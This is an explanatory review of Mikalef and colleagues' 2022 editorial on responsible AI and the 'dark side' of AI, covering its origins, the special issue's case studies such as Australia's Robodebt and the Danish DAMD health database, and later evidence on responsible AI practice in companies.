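# "Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and 'the dark side' of AI" (Mikalef and others, 2022)

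## What the editorial is and where its ideas came from

*Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and 'the dark side' of AI* is a 2022 guest editorial in the *European Journal of Information Systems*. Patrick Mikalef, Kieran Conboy, Jenny Eriksson Lundström and Aleš Popovič wrote it to introduce a special issue on the harms of data analytics and artificial intelligence (AI). All four work in information systems research, which studies how organisations and people build, adopt and use information technology. "Responsible AI" means a set of principles for how organisations should develop, deploy and govern AI. Researchers use "the dark side" to mean the harmful effects of a technology and its use. Mikalef and his colleagues argue that researchers who begin by asking what harm AI does or could do can work out, before the harm occurs, what the principles must prevent.

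### How the editorial came about

"Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and 'the dark side' of AI" (Mikalef and others, 2022) is a guest editorial, which introduces the papers in a themed journal issue. Journals often assign such issues to guest editors, who write the call for papers, manage the review and write the editorial. This one runs from page 257 to page 268 of volume 31, issue 3. The University of Galway, where co-author Conboy is a professor, lists it with 308 citations in Scopus, which is a lot for an introduction.

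Although the editorial cites other work, its authors collected no data. They say they reviewed their field's writing on the dark side of AI, but they don't describe a search or say how many papers they read, so nobody could repeat the review. They offer an argument and a long list of research questions, and most of the new evidence is in the seven papers that follow.

Work on the special issue had begun by October 2019, when Conboy (2019), in *Reminder*, a message to the field's AISWorld mailing list, asked for papers on the "misplaced assumptions and potential dangers" that AI might bring into organisations, and on how analytics and AI drive digital business strategy. The message excluded purely computer science papers. The guest editors planned a workshop in Munich that December and hoped to publish in spring 2021. Conboy (2020), in *EJIS Special Issue on The Dark Side of Analytics and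 Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the description and gave authors until the end of March. Neither message mentions responsible AI. The guest editors seem to have added the responsible AI principles later, to organise papers submitted in response to a call about harm.

The issue came out a year late. Richard Goodman, who managed the journal for its publisher, announced it on 20 May 2022 in *EJIS New Special Issue entitled "The Dark Side of Analytics and AI"* (Goodman, 2022). The notice names Michael Myers and Kieran Conboy as "The Editors". Conboy was therefore both an editor of the journal, as Cutter's short professional profile *Kieran Conboy* also records, and one of the issue's four guest editors. Academic editors often work on special issues, and there is nothing improper in that. But his dual role means that the editorial partly reflects the journal's own view of where its field should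 go, and its publication there does not show that an outside referee approved the argument.

### Learning from harm before it happens

The editorial's introductory example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft designed it for "conversational understanding", and it picked up phrases from the people who wrote to it, some of whom taught it misogynist and racist phrases. Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours.

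That result was an unintended consequence in the sense the editorial's argument requires, because nobody at Microsoft aimed at it. They could surely have foreseen it, though, since a program that learns from strangers will also learn from hostile ones. The editorial's thesis depends on there being many such cases, where nobody wanted the harm but someone could have foreseen it if it had been anyone's job to look.

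Mikalef and colleagues argue that organisations took up responsible AI largely in response to prominent failures, and that the debate about what to fix tends to follow the latest headlines. When biased hiring tools make the news, for example, the debate turns to fairness, and harms that go unreported get less attention. Researchers add to the problem when they treat odd or deviant cases as outliers and leave them out of serious study. As a remedy, Mikalef and colleagues propose what they call a dark-side lens. A researcher starts from the harm, asks how it arose and what kept it going, and passes the answer to the people who write policies and safeguards. Used "pre-emptively", the lens would let those people imagine a bad outcome while the system is still being designed.

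The editorial's weak point is its attempt to draw foresight from past failures. Tay had already gone wrong before anyone tried to learn from it, as had the biased recruiting software and the mislabelled photographs that the authors cite elsewhere. Anticipating problems from such cases requires some reason to expect the next system to fail the way the last one did, and a procedure for checking. The editorial offers many questions but no such procedure, and the field was slow to supply one. Benbya, Strich and Trieu (2025), in *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research*, complain that their colleagues still typically examine unintended consequences only after these have surfaced in practice. Franz Strich also co-wrote one of the special issue's seven papers.

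### Where the "dark side" came from

The wish to look ahead also came from the older of the two lines of research that the editorial joins, on the dark side of information technology (IT). That research started with worries about surveillance. In the 1980s scholars noticed that computers that record each task as a worker performs it also give managers a new means of control. Tarafdar, Gupta and Turel trace the research from there in *Special Issue on "Dark Side of Information Technology Use"*, their introduction to a 2015 issue of the *Information Systems Journal*. They move through computer anxiety, electronic monitoring and job losses to more recent topics, including technostress (the stress that people suffer from using technology), addiction to technology, constant interruptions and the misuse of company systems. They define "dark" very broadly, as any negative phenomenon that is associated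 with IT use and could damage the wellbeing of individuals, organisations or societies.

The "dark side" label caught on in this field around 2012. That August, a panel at a conference in Seattle described academic research on the negative impacts of IT as "emerging and as yet nascent" (Tarafdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012, *The digital future*). Tarafdar, Gupta and Turel (2013) wrote in *The dark side of information technology use* that researchers were beginning to focus on the "complex and often alarming ways" in which IT affects organisational and social life. The panellists' write-up, *Reflecting on the "dark side" of information technology use* (D'Arcy, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), sorted the subject into stress, overload, interruptions, addiction and misuse. Mikalef and colleagues open with nearly the same sentence as the 2013 piece. They give no reference there, though they cite the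 piece a paragraph later for the idea of acting pre-emptively. They too describe the field as "beginning" to pay attention, which is hard to take at face value after nine years of panels and special issues. The real change by 2022 was in the technology under study.

That change matters more than the borrowed wording. Most of the earlier research looked at individuals and the technology they used, such as employees worn down by email or people who could not stay off a social network. Tarafdar and colleagues noted that most papers in their 2015 issue focused on individuals and contained little about mitigation. McCarthy and Busch (2024), in *Theorising the Digital Artefact in Dark Sides Research*, add that studies of problematic use have relied mainly on one-off surveys in which students report their own habits. The people AI harms are often not its users. A job applicant rejected by a hiring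 model has never used the model and may not know it exists, so a survey of users about stress would miss that applicant.

The older literature contained hints of this wider kind of harm. In their 2015 introduction, Tarafdar and colleagues discuss the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell 1,000 points within minutes, and blame such crashes largely on very fast automated trading. They also go further on method than the 2022 editorial, suggesting scenario planning, experiments in simulated settings, and a search for design features likely to cause stress or addiction, so that designers can remove them. They concede that designers and users cannot foresee every bad effect. The 2022 thesis therefore looks more like an existing programme applied to AI and tied to a list of principles than a new discovery.

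The editorial's more critical tone came from organisation studies, a neighbouring field. In *Theorizing and Researching the Dark Side of Organization*, Linstead, Maréchal and Griffin (2014) date the visible start of their stream of research to the 1990s and describe frustration with mainstream work that tends to "overlook, ignore or suppress" difficult ethical and political questions. Mikalef and colleagues repeat those three verbs and find it "perhaps ironic" that AI research in their field had not yet borrowed the "dark side" metaphor. Organisation scholars had also disagreed about what the metaphor means. In the same journal issue as Linstead and colleagues' paper, *Light in the darkness* (McCabe, 2014), a study of managers at a bank, distinguishes writers who treat the dark side as a malfunction from more critical ones who think it is part of how organisations normally work under capitalism.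 Mikalef and colleagues take up that dispute when they question three of their own field's assumptions about the dark side.

The last source is *Being Promethean* (Conboy, 2019), an earlier editorial in the same journal. Mikalef and others take their opening contrast from it. They write that we measure technological progress by whether it makes people "faster, better, stronger, and happier", but that its side effects include people who are unhealthier, sadder and exhausted.

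### Where "responsible AI" came from

The second line of work is younger and came mostly from outside universities. In the late 2010s, companies such as Google and IBM, consultancies, national governments and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, all issued principles for AI. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group, which held an open consultation and in 2019 produced guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Mikalef and colleagues add compliance with laws and regulations as an eighth, and build their research agenda on these eight principles.

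To show how common such initiatives had become, the editorial cites a report from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as documenting 38 of them. The report, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020), actually compares 36 documents. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but the figure is also narrower than the editorial implies, because Fjeld and colleagues selected prominent documents and didn't try to count them all. A 2019 survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, which the editorial also cites, found 84.

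The editorial gives two definitions of responsible AI that do not quite match. In the introduction, it is a set of statements about how AI "generally ought to be developed, deployed, and governed", a wording that goes back to the AI ethicists Andreas Theodorou and Virginia Dignum. A section later, it is a set of principles that ensure ethical, transparent and accountable use of AI in keeping with users' expectations, organisational values and society's laws and norms, a definition taken from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services. The first definition allows an organisation to be judged by principles independent of it, while the second judges it partly by its own values, which works in its favour. Mikalef and colleagues speak of a "growing consensus" and do not mention the difference.

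Later writers have been less sure of the consensus. *Unravelling Responsible AI*, a review of existing reviews by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, finds that the term is widely used across industry, research and policy, overlaps with related terms, and still needs clarifying. Dignum, whose 2019 book did much to establish the term, recalls in *From Responsible AI to Custodianship of AI* (2025) that the point was to stop people treating ethics as an afterthought, and says that others have since "captured and hollowed out" the phrase until it stands for checklists. Mikalef and others had a milder complaint in 2022. Scholars had written a fair amount about governing AI at the level of society and regulation, but had done very little empirical work on what happens inside organisations and to the people in them. Mikalef and others wanted their own field to fill that gap.

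### What counts as AI, and which harms count

The editorial takes its definition of AI from *Artificial intelligence capability* (Mikalef and Gupta, 2021), which counts a system as AI if it can make sense of data, draw conclusions from it and learn from it, all in pursuit of goals that an organisation or society has "predetermined". This is an odd source for an editorial about harm, because Mikalef and Gupta were measuring how well firms can use AI, and found that firms with more of this capability were more creative and performed better. The definition therefore describes AI as a manager hopes to see it, by the goals it serves, and leaves out side effects.

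The editorial's definition of AI deliberately names no technique. It covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants, a chatbot like Tay, and the large language models that reached the general public with ChatGPT six months after the issue appeared. This breadth has helped the editorial stay relevant. The abstract describes AI more loosely, as technologies that let people analyse data and use the results to improve or automate decisions. That wording does not require a system to learn, so a fixed formula in a government computer would count, and the special issue has room for such systems because it covers "analytics" as well as AI. As a result, a reader cannot tell from the label "AI" whether a given harm comes from machine learning or from automated bureaucracy in general. The two may well need different remedies, since retraining a model does not fix a bad formula.

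The harms the editorial discusses are organisational and social. They fall on employees, customers, citizens who depend on public services, and sometimes the firm that bought the system. The authors mention the fear of losing control of AI altogether in only one clause, where they write that the debate about principles arose from harmful outcomes together with the threat of losing "control or autonomy over superior AI entities". They never say what such an entity would be or how anyone would lose control of it. They cite a 2015 research agenda by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark that takes this problem seriously, but only to support the general remark that AI should be robust and safe. Their discussion of human oversight covers how to divide work between people and software and how to check the software's decisions.

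The call for papers explains most of this omission, since it invited work on business strategy and excluded pure computer science. The definition of AI explains some of the rest. If an AI system's goals are "predetermined" by an organisation, the people to watch are those who set the goals and put the system to use.

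## Harms reported in the special issue

A government set the goals in the special issue's best-documented case. Two of the seven papers provide most of the issue's evidence about real events, and each follows one system over several years. One system recovered welfare debts in Australia and the other collected patient records in Denmark. Goodman's notice lists both papers as empirical research, along with papers on ridesharing and business analytics. Of the other three, one develops a theory and two review earlier studies.

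### Robodebt

Centrelink, the agency that pays unemployment benefits in Australia, used to compare its records with the tax office's, and staff looked into any mismatch. In 2016 it automated the job with a system the press called Robodebt. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* says the government hoped to recover A$2.3 billion. The article also mentions an estimate that 860,000 people owed an average of A$1,400 each from 2010 to 2013. That comes to about A$1.2 billion, so the government would have needed nearly as much again from other years to reach its target.

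*Algorithmic Decision-Making and System Destructiveness*, by Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, is the special issue's paper on the scheme. It examines how the scheme started, what sustained it and how it lost its legitimacy. Most of the detail below comes from a plainer account by the same five researchers, a case for students called *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* (2023).

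The central error was income averaging. Centrelink held people's income for each fortnight, but the tax office held only a total for the year, so the system spread that total evenly over the year to compare the two.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that the person earns in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives the full benefit. The tax office records her income for the year as $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

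| Per fortnight | In work | Out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | none claimed | $50 |

Averaging made it appear that she earned $900 over the threshold each fortnight while unemployed, which would cut her benefit by $450. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging would have done no harm if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, so the false debts fell most heavily on people with irregular work.

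Staff could have checked the estimates before they became debts, but the new system treated every mismatch as an overpayment and sent out a demand, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*. Nobody checked the letters before they went out, and some went to old addresses. The letters didn't mention averaging or give the helpline number. Recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't pay and had no benefit or tax refund to deduct from, Centrelink passed the debt to private collectors. Abbas, in a separate case study, calls the averaging method "inherently erroneous". Centrelink could have found this out beforehand, but it never tested whether the system would overstate debts.

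By the end of 2018 the government had collected about A$865 million. People who received the letters described depression, anxiety and thoughts of suicide. Centrelink staff struggled with the number of calls, and the agency offered them training in dealing with aggressive customers.

The scheme lasted as long as it did partly because Centrelink dealt with each complaint separately. A tribunal that reviews government decisions kept ruling in favour of people who challenged their debts, and Centrelink accepted those rulings but didn't apply them to anyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, recommended changes in 2017. Centrelink responded with clearer letters and more helpline staff but kept averaging incomes. A court ruled a debt unlawful only after a legal aid body sued in 2019, and the government then froze automated collection.

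#### What officials found later

A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface, in which the commissioner calls income averaging "patently unreliable" and notes how little interest anyone took in whether the scheme was legal. The commissioner also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which announced in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was a manager at the department that ran Centrelink, who intentionally misled another department while a 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. The other was a senior official who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, according to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*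 (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, a member of parliament.

That last finding also matters for the research. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues rely on the Ombudsman's 2017 report for much of their teaching case, and we now know that someone had deliberately misled the office that wrote it. They could hardly have known this at the time, but a case study built from public documents will miss whatever officials kept out of them, including, in this case, deception. The deception also bears on whether "unintended" is the right word for the harm.

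The government settled a first class action in 2021. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues put the cost at A$1.8 billion, but SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the settlement at A$112 million, so the larger figure apparently includes refunds and cancelled debts. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement, which gives about 125,000 people a total of A$475 million. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, slightly more than the scheme was meant to recover. The government planned to pay the new compensation by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

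Robodebt is unusually good evidence about cause for a single case, because anyone can redo the sums and see that averaging produces false debts. It's much harder to say why the government continued for three years after the problems became public. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues propose mechanisms that they think will apply to other schemes. They may be right, but they studied one programme in one country and had no similar agency that stopped in time to compare it with.

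### The Danish health database

DAMD, the Danish General Practitioners Database, began with a group of family doctors who wanted to know how well they were treating their patients. *The dark side of data ecosystems* (Aaen, Nielsen and Carugati, 2022) follows the database over 15 years, from its emergence to its collapse. *Dangers of the digital fit* (Wadmann and Hoeyer, 2018) is an independent account based on public documents and interviews with 15 people, some of them closely involved.

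One of the founders told Wadmann and Hoeyer that a doctor might have 20 diabetic patients who were doing well and not notice another 50 who never came in. The founders' solution was a program that copied coded information from a doctor's records every day and sent it to a central quality unit. The unit sent back reports that compared the doctor's results with national averages and flagged patients who had missed a check-up. Doctors liked it, and even one who later led the campaign against DAMD said it gave "a fantastic overview".

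At this stage the project was legal and, according to Mikalef and colleagues, had approval to collect data on four diseases. Other people then found uses for the data. The regional authorities wanted something in return for helping to pay for the database, and in 2010 they negotiated an agreement that required doctors to install the program and code their patients' visits for eight conditions. The developers also changed the program so that it copied everything in the medical record except the written case notes. By 2013 more than 96% of family doctors were taking part, according to a slide presentation by Carugati, who co-wrote the special issue paper (*With great data comes great responsibility*).

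Some of the data went to a public website where patients could read their own records. The website used different diagnostic codes, and the conversion didn't always work, so a few codes for mental strain came out as pyromania. Researchers used anonymised data in about 80 projects. Regional officials hoped to use the database to check on individual doctors, and national politicians talked about health data as a source of economic growth.

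Aaen and colleagues call these changes function creep, stakeholder creep and data creep, meaning that the database gained more uses, more interested parties and more data. Carugati says they chose "creep" because it suggests something sneaky and because early success can hide the danger.

In 2013 the doctors and the regions disagreed over a new contract, partly because the regions wanted performance data on individual doctors. The national government prepared a law to fine doctors who didn't report. A small group of doctors traced where their data went and discovered that the quality unit could see far more than they thought they had agreed to share. Two of them reported the unit and a regional government to the police, and with about 70 colleagues they publicly uninstalled the program. About 20,000 citizens asked to opt out. By the autumn of 2014 the health authorities had concluded that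 the data collection was probably illegal, and they suspended all of it, including the part that had been lawful from the start. Doctors and regions took another three years to agree on a more limited replacement.

The two studies explain the collapse differently. Aaen and colleagues blame the reuse of data, while Wadmann and Hoeyer think the way reuse grew mattered more. Each new use took no extra effort from the doctors, so they didn't notice it and had no occasion to object until there were already many uses. The explanations are compatible, but they lead to different advice. If reuse is the problem, managers should refuse more requests, and one of Carugati's slides tells leaders to "Say NO!" If the problem is that the doctors didn't notice, managers could allow new uses as long as they told the doctors and negotiated each one.

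I doubt that one case can settle this. The doctors were already in a bitter contract dispute, which might have ended the database whatever happened to the data. Some of what the doctors feared never happened. The quality unit refused the regions' requests for performance data, and Wadmann and Hoeyer could not determine whether anyone had concrete plans to sell the data. The harm to patients is also less clear than in Robodebt. Insurers reportedly pressed people for printouts of their records, but nobody knows how common this was.

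The doctors could uninstall the program, but Australian benefit claimants who received a Robodebt letter had few alternatives and a lot to lose. McCarthy and Busch describe a later study of Robodebt in which Thompson, Samson and Kurnia warn that untrustworthy systems are especially dangerous for people in that position.

### The other five papers

Olivera Marjanovic, Dubravka Cecez-Kecmanovic and Richard Vidgen also write about automated welfare decisions, but they aim to develop a theory of "algorithmic justice". They argue that the injustice is systemic, and that lawmakers must take care not to write it into the legal framework. Robodebt helps show why such a theory might be useful. Centrelink applied the same formula to everyone, which sounds fair, but it wronged people whose income varied. Researchers can use a theory like this to decide what to look for, but not to measure how often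 it happens.

The papers on ridesharing and business analytics mostly study perceptions, which researchers usually collect with questionnaires. Xusen Cheng and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI-based applications saw less benefit in them, and that people perceived less risk when companies had safeguards and told users about them. Nripendra Rana and colleagues looked at how using AI in business analytics could make a firm less efficient and less competitive, and they urge managers to choose systems they can explain.

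It's easy to read too much into results of this kind, because the cause could run in either direction. Safeguards may reassure people, or trusting people may be more inclined to believe in safeguards. Similarly, managers at a struggling firm may be readier to blame its software. A researcher could test the effect of safeguards by showing them to some users, chosen at random, and not to others. But the experiment would only measure reassurance, and a company could make its customers feel much safer while collecting just as much data about them. Mikalef and colleagues report no sample sizes or effect sizes for either paper, so a reader of the editorial can't tell how strong the relationships were.

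One of the two reviews, by Nima Kordzadeh and Maryam Ghasemaghaei, covers algorithmic bias. Their most useful finding is that most of the papers they read discussed the ethical, legal and design implications of bias, and few tested their claims against data. Mikalef and colleagues repeat this and write that the special issue supplies "such empirical evidence". I don't think it does, at least for bias. None of the four empirical papers sets out to compare how an AI system treats different groups. The closest is the one on Robodebt, whose errors fell more heavily on people with irregular incomes.

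Lisa Marie Giermindl and colleagues review people analytics, the use of data about employees to make decisions about them. They warn that it can make decisions more opaque and further removed from anyone accountable for them. The risk is plausible, and something similar happened to Centrelink claimants. But a review of possible dangers doesn't establish how many employers have encountered them, and its evidence about causes is only as strong as the studies it covers.

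### Which systems learned from data?

Robodebt wasn't AI under the editorial's formal definition, which requires a system to learn from data. It matched two sets of records and divided income by the number of fortnights, and it would have repeated the same mistake however many cases it processed. DAMD doesn't seem to qualify either. It copied records, combined them and produced reports, and neither study of it describes a model that learned from data. So both cases are weak evidence about machine learning in particular.

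Among the other papers, those by Cheng and colleagues and by Rana and colleagues are about AI, but the editorial doesn't identify a particular model whose errors they examined. The reviews cover research on learning systems and on other kinds of system.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that Centrelink's staff couldn't always explain how Robodebt had arrived at a debt, even though its method can be described in one sentence. Much of the discussion of transparency in AI concerns models so complicated that even their makers struggle to explain a result. A better technique for explaining such models would not have helped the staff, but telling people about the averaging and having someone check the result before sending a letter probably would have.

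### The three headline cases

Mikalef and colleagues also mention three failures from the news, at Amazon, Facebook and Google, and conclude from them that developers should be careful about how they label data and train their systems.

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best of the three examples because its bias came from the data it learned from. The editorial cites a 2018 Reuters report that the company had scrapped the tool for being biased against women. Amazon's engineers had trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's".

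The Facebook case is real too, though the editorial describes it loosely as "mis-tagging individuals as primates". In September 2021 Facebook's software asked people who had watched a video featuring Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. The company apologised. The editorial cites an article whose headline is about a different subject, face detection at Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

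The Google case is the doubtful one. The editorial refers to a "biased hiring AI application" that disadvantaged women and Asian candidates. It cites a 2021 article in IT Pro, a technology news site, headlined "Google to settle hiring bias accusations for $3.8 million". The settlement was with the US Department of Labor and covered pay as well as hiring. The headline doesn't mention AI, and companies can discriminate in hiring without using software. The settlement also doesn't prove the accusations. Unless there is evidence that an algorithm made or influenced those hiring decisions, the case shouldn't be on a list of AI failures and doesn't support a lesson about training data.

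## Eight principles of responsible AI and whether they guide practice

The editorial's research agenda begins with the three headline cases. Fairness already gets attention because of stories like these, and Mikalef and colleagues want researchers to give the other principles equal attention. They take one principle at a time, ask what harm follows when an organisation neglects it, and turn the answer into research questions. For example, if nobody can tell why a model rejected a loan application, the applicant can't contest the decision and the bank can't find its mistake. A researcher might then ask what kind of explanation would help either of them.

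### The eight principles

Seven of the eight principles come from the European Commission's expert group, though the editorial shortens some of the names.

| Principle in the editorial | Requirement in the expert group's 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
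| Data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight |
| Societal well-being | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Laws and regulations | None of the seven; the guidelines treat lawfulness as a separate condition |

The principles' names no longer include privacy, human agency or the environment, but the discussion still covers unauthorised access to data, people's autonomy when they work with AI, and the energy that AI consumes.

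Legal compliance differs from the other seven principles, which describe qualities that a system or an organisation should have. The law might require all of those qualities or none, depending on the country. An organisation can also obey an unjust law, a danger that Marjanovic and colleagues warn about.

### What the editorial asks researchers to do

The most specific proposals concern fairness. Researchers usually study bias in dedicated papers, but Mikalef and colleagues want every study to address it. A paper presenting a new AI application would be convincing only if it discussed the application's limits on fairness and ideally tested for them. A journal could require this for publication. Conboy was an editor of the journal that published the editorial, but the editorial announces no such rule.

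They also complain that most studies of fairness look at a single decision, such as one round of hiring, and they use a 30-year career to show what this misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promotion would add 10 a year to an employee's pay. If a biased system denies her the promotion at the start of year 2, she loses 290 over the remaining 29 years. If it does so at the start of year 29, she loses only 20. An audit that counts denied promotions would count the two errors equally, although the first costs her more than 14 times as much.

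This assumes that she never catches up. If she gets the early promotion two years late, she loses 20 in both cases. Mikalef and colleagues have reason to expect worse, because someone passed over early may also miss the training that leads to later promotions. Someone who loses her job in year 2 may have no later years in that career.

Small biases can also add up. If a group is 5% less likely than others to pass each of five promotion rounds, its members are about 23% less likely to pass all five, but a study of any one round would find only the 5% difference. To measure the combined effect, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, during which their employers would keep replacing the software.

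On transparency, Mikalef and others ask how people understand different forms of explanation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In one of these studies, from 2020, data scientists used tools meant to show why a model behaves as it does. They trusted charts they didn't fully understand, and explained away suspicious behaviour by the model. Later studies found the same habit. An explanation can therefore make a bad model look sound even to a specialist, and a rejected loan applicant is unlikely to be better at spotting the problem.

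The questions about accountability concern who answers for what during a project. Mikalef and colleagues want organisations to put "anchors" at different points in a project so that people can later trace why a decision went wrong. They also ask what level of safety an application should reach at each phase of development and how to check that it has, but they don't suggest a level.

Mikalef and others propose that organisations remove errors and social prejudice from the data they use, but warn that too much cleaning can make the results worse. For instance, a hospital that deletes every incomplete record might mostly delete the records of patients who rarely see a doctor, leaving its model with the least data about them.

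The legal concern is that an organisation may break a vague rule by accident, or avoid AI altogether for fear of the consequences. Parts of the European Union's AI Act, including its first prohibitions and its duties for makers of general-purpose models, took effect in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps*. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now fine those makers.

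Unclear regulation may hinder responsible AI work at some companies and encourage it at others. In Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% of businesses name regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle to this work. But Deng and colleagues find that staff often use regulation, including future rules, to persuade their employers to pay for it.

The remaining questions are much broader. Under robustness and safety, Mikalef and colleagues ask how designers should handle ethical dilemmas when cultures disagree about what is acceptable, and how to guard against data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the data a model learns from. Under human oversight, they ask how to divide work between people and machines, and object to having people check only the exceptions. Societal well-being covers retraining for displaced workers, polarising content on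 online platforms and AI's energy use. Each of these could occupy a whole research field, so the questions give researchers little help in deciding where to start.

### Are the principles too abstract?

In their closing section, Mikalef and colleagues call the principles "quite high-level and abstract" and say these give practitioners little guidance on the realities of using AI. This is an awkward conclusion to an agenda organised by those principles. Earlier, they ask researchers to turn the principles into "concrete governance practices that shape AI governance practices", which is circular.

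Robodebt is a good test of whether the agenda does any better. The editorial discusses the scheme under data governance, human oversight and societal well-being, which all fit. However, Centrelink needed someone whose job was to check the averaged debts before the letters went out. Such a check is compatible with all three principles, but a manager could sincerely support them and never think of it.

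Parts of the agenda escape this criticism. Testing every new application for bias and measuring bias over a career are things a researcher can do. Most of the other questions tell researchers what to study without telling a manager what to change. That's a reasonable aim for an academic editorial, and the authors call their agenda a starting point, but it gives the practitioners they worry about little more guidance than they already had.

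Taking the principles one by one also hides the conflicts between them. Mikalef and colleagues describe the principles as "complementary" and mention trade-offs only briefly, under robustness and safety. Stanford HAI reports recent studies in which training a model to do better on one dimension of responsible AI consistently made it worse on others. For example, improving privacy reduced fairness, and improving safety reduced accuracy. A bank faces a similar conflict when it wants to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. It needs to know its customers' ethnicity, but privacy is a reason not to collect it. Listing the principles doesn't settle which one should give way, so someone has to decide.

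### What companies have done

Companies have changed their behaviour. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners had never tested a model for bias, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident or following the lead of one committed colleague. Studies published since 2023 describe established testing procedures, and some teams now consider bias before building anything. Mikalef and others called for this kind of change in their 2022 editorial, but regulation and customer pressure are more likely causes than an academic journal.

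Even so, more than 100 of the 161 papers report that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract for everyday work. One of them, a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found that companies struggled to apply guidelines published by big technology firms, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of building an AI system. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues similarly noticed that researchers keep asking for frameworks people can use, even as the number of frameworks grows.

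More specific instructions wouldn't solve everything, because people also get specific tasks wrong. Some practitioners in the studies tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. This often fails because other information reveals the person's sex, as the word "women's" did in the CVs that Amazon's tool read. Other practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what they meant, then picked some to justify the model. The editorial's demand that everyone test for bias would not help these people much unless someone also taught them which test to use.

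More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than building and releasing products. This is a bigger problem than abstraction, or at least an equally common one. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and often work to deadlines set by the people whose product they are checking, so even a clear guideline is of little use if they have too little time to follow it. If this is the main obstacle, researchers who keep refining the principles are working on the wrong problem.

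It is hard to tell from these studies which obstacle matters more. Two-thirds used interviews, which provide good evidence of what practitioners find frustrating, but only two ran controlled experiments, so the evidence of what would help is weak. Only nine studies included participants from Asia.

Larger groups of companies show a similar gap between stated policy and daily practice. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies. Of these, 43.7% publicly say they have an AI strategy, but only 13% say it follows a formal governance framework, and 12.4% report a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. The true shares are probably higher, because the figures come from public information and companies may well have rules they don't publish.

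Stanford HAI reports a more encouraging trend, with the share of businesses that have no responsible AI policy falling from 24% to 11% in 2025. Both sets of figures can be true, since a company can have a policy that leaves out who checks the system's decisions. The index also cites a McKinsey survey that scores companies' responsible AI practices from 1 to 4. The global average for 2025 was 2.3, according to a summary of the index by the law firm Burges Salmon. At level 2 a company is still working the practices into the organisation, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place.

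### Governance as an answer

Mikalef and Conboy, who co-wrote the editorial, later tried to fill the gap. Mikalef surveyed the difficulties of turning principles into governance in a 2024 book chapter, *Responsible AI governance*. Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy (2025) made a fuller attempt in *Responsible artificial intelligence governance*, a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject. They found the literature disjointed and sometimes shallow, and concluded that researchers still had a limited understanding of how to put the principles into practice.

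Mikalef and others propose a framework that divides governance into structural, procedural and relational practices. They also ask what leads organisations to adopt these practices and what effects the practices have. In research on IT governance, structural practices usually define who holds which role and who can make which decisions. Procedural practices are the steps people must follow, and relational practices are the ways they share knowledge and work together.

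These categories are more useful for examining Robodebt than the eight principles are, because they lead to questions whose answers an investigator could look up, and each answer suggests something to fix. A structural question is who at Centrelink had the authority to stop the letters. A procedural one is whether anyone had to test the averaging before launch. A relational one is how a tribunal's ruling on a single debt could have reached the people who ran the scheme.

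The framework still doesn't establish which practices work. It comes from a review of existing studies and leads to another agenda for future research, three years after the first.

Mikalef and colleagues define responsible AI as a set of principles. In another 2022 editorial, *Responsible AI*, Vassilakopoulou, Parmiggiani and colleagues define it instead as a practice of developing, using and governing AI. Obwegeser, Peškova and colleagues (2026), in *Digital responsibility as responsible organizing*, argue that many failures happen in organisations that know the principles well but haven't settled who can delay or stop a launch. They also describe a problem that no single company can solve. One firm may supply the model, another build it into a product and a third use it on the public, and each can endorse the principles while assuming that one of the others is responsible.

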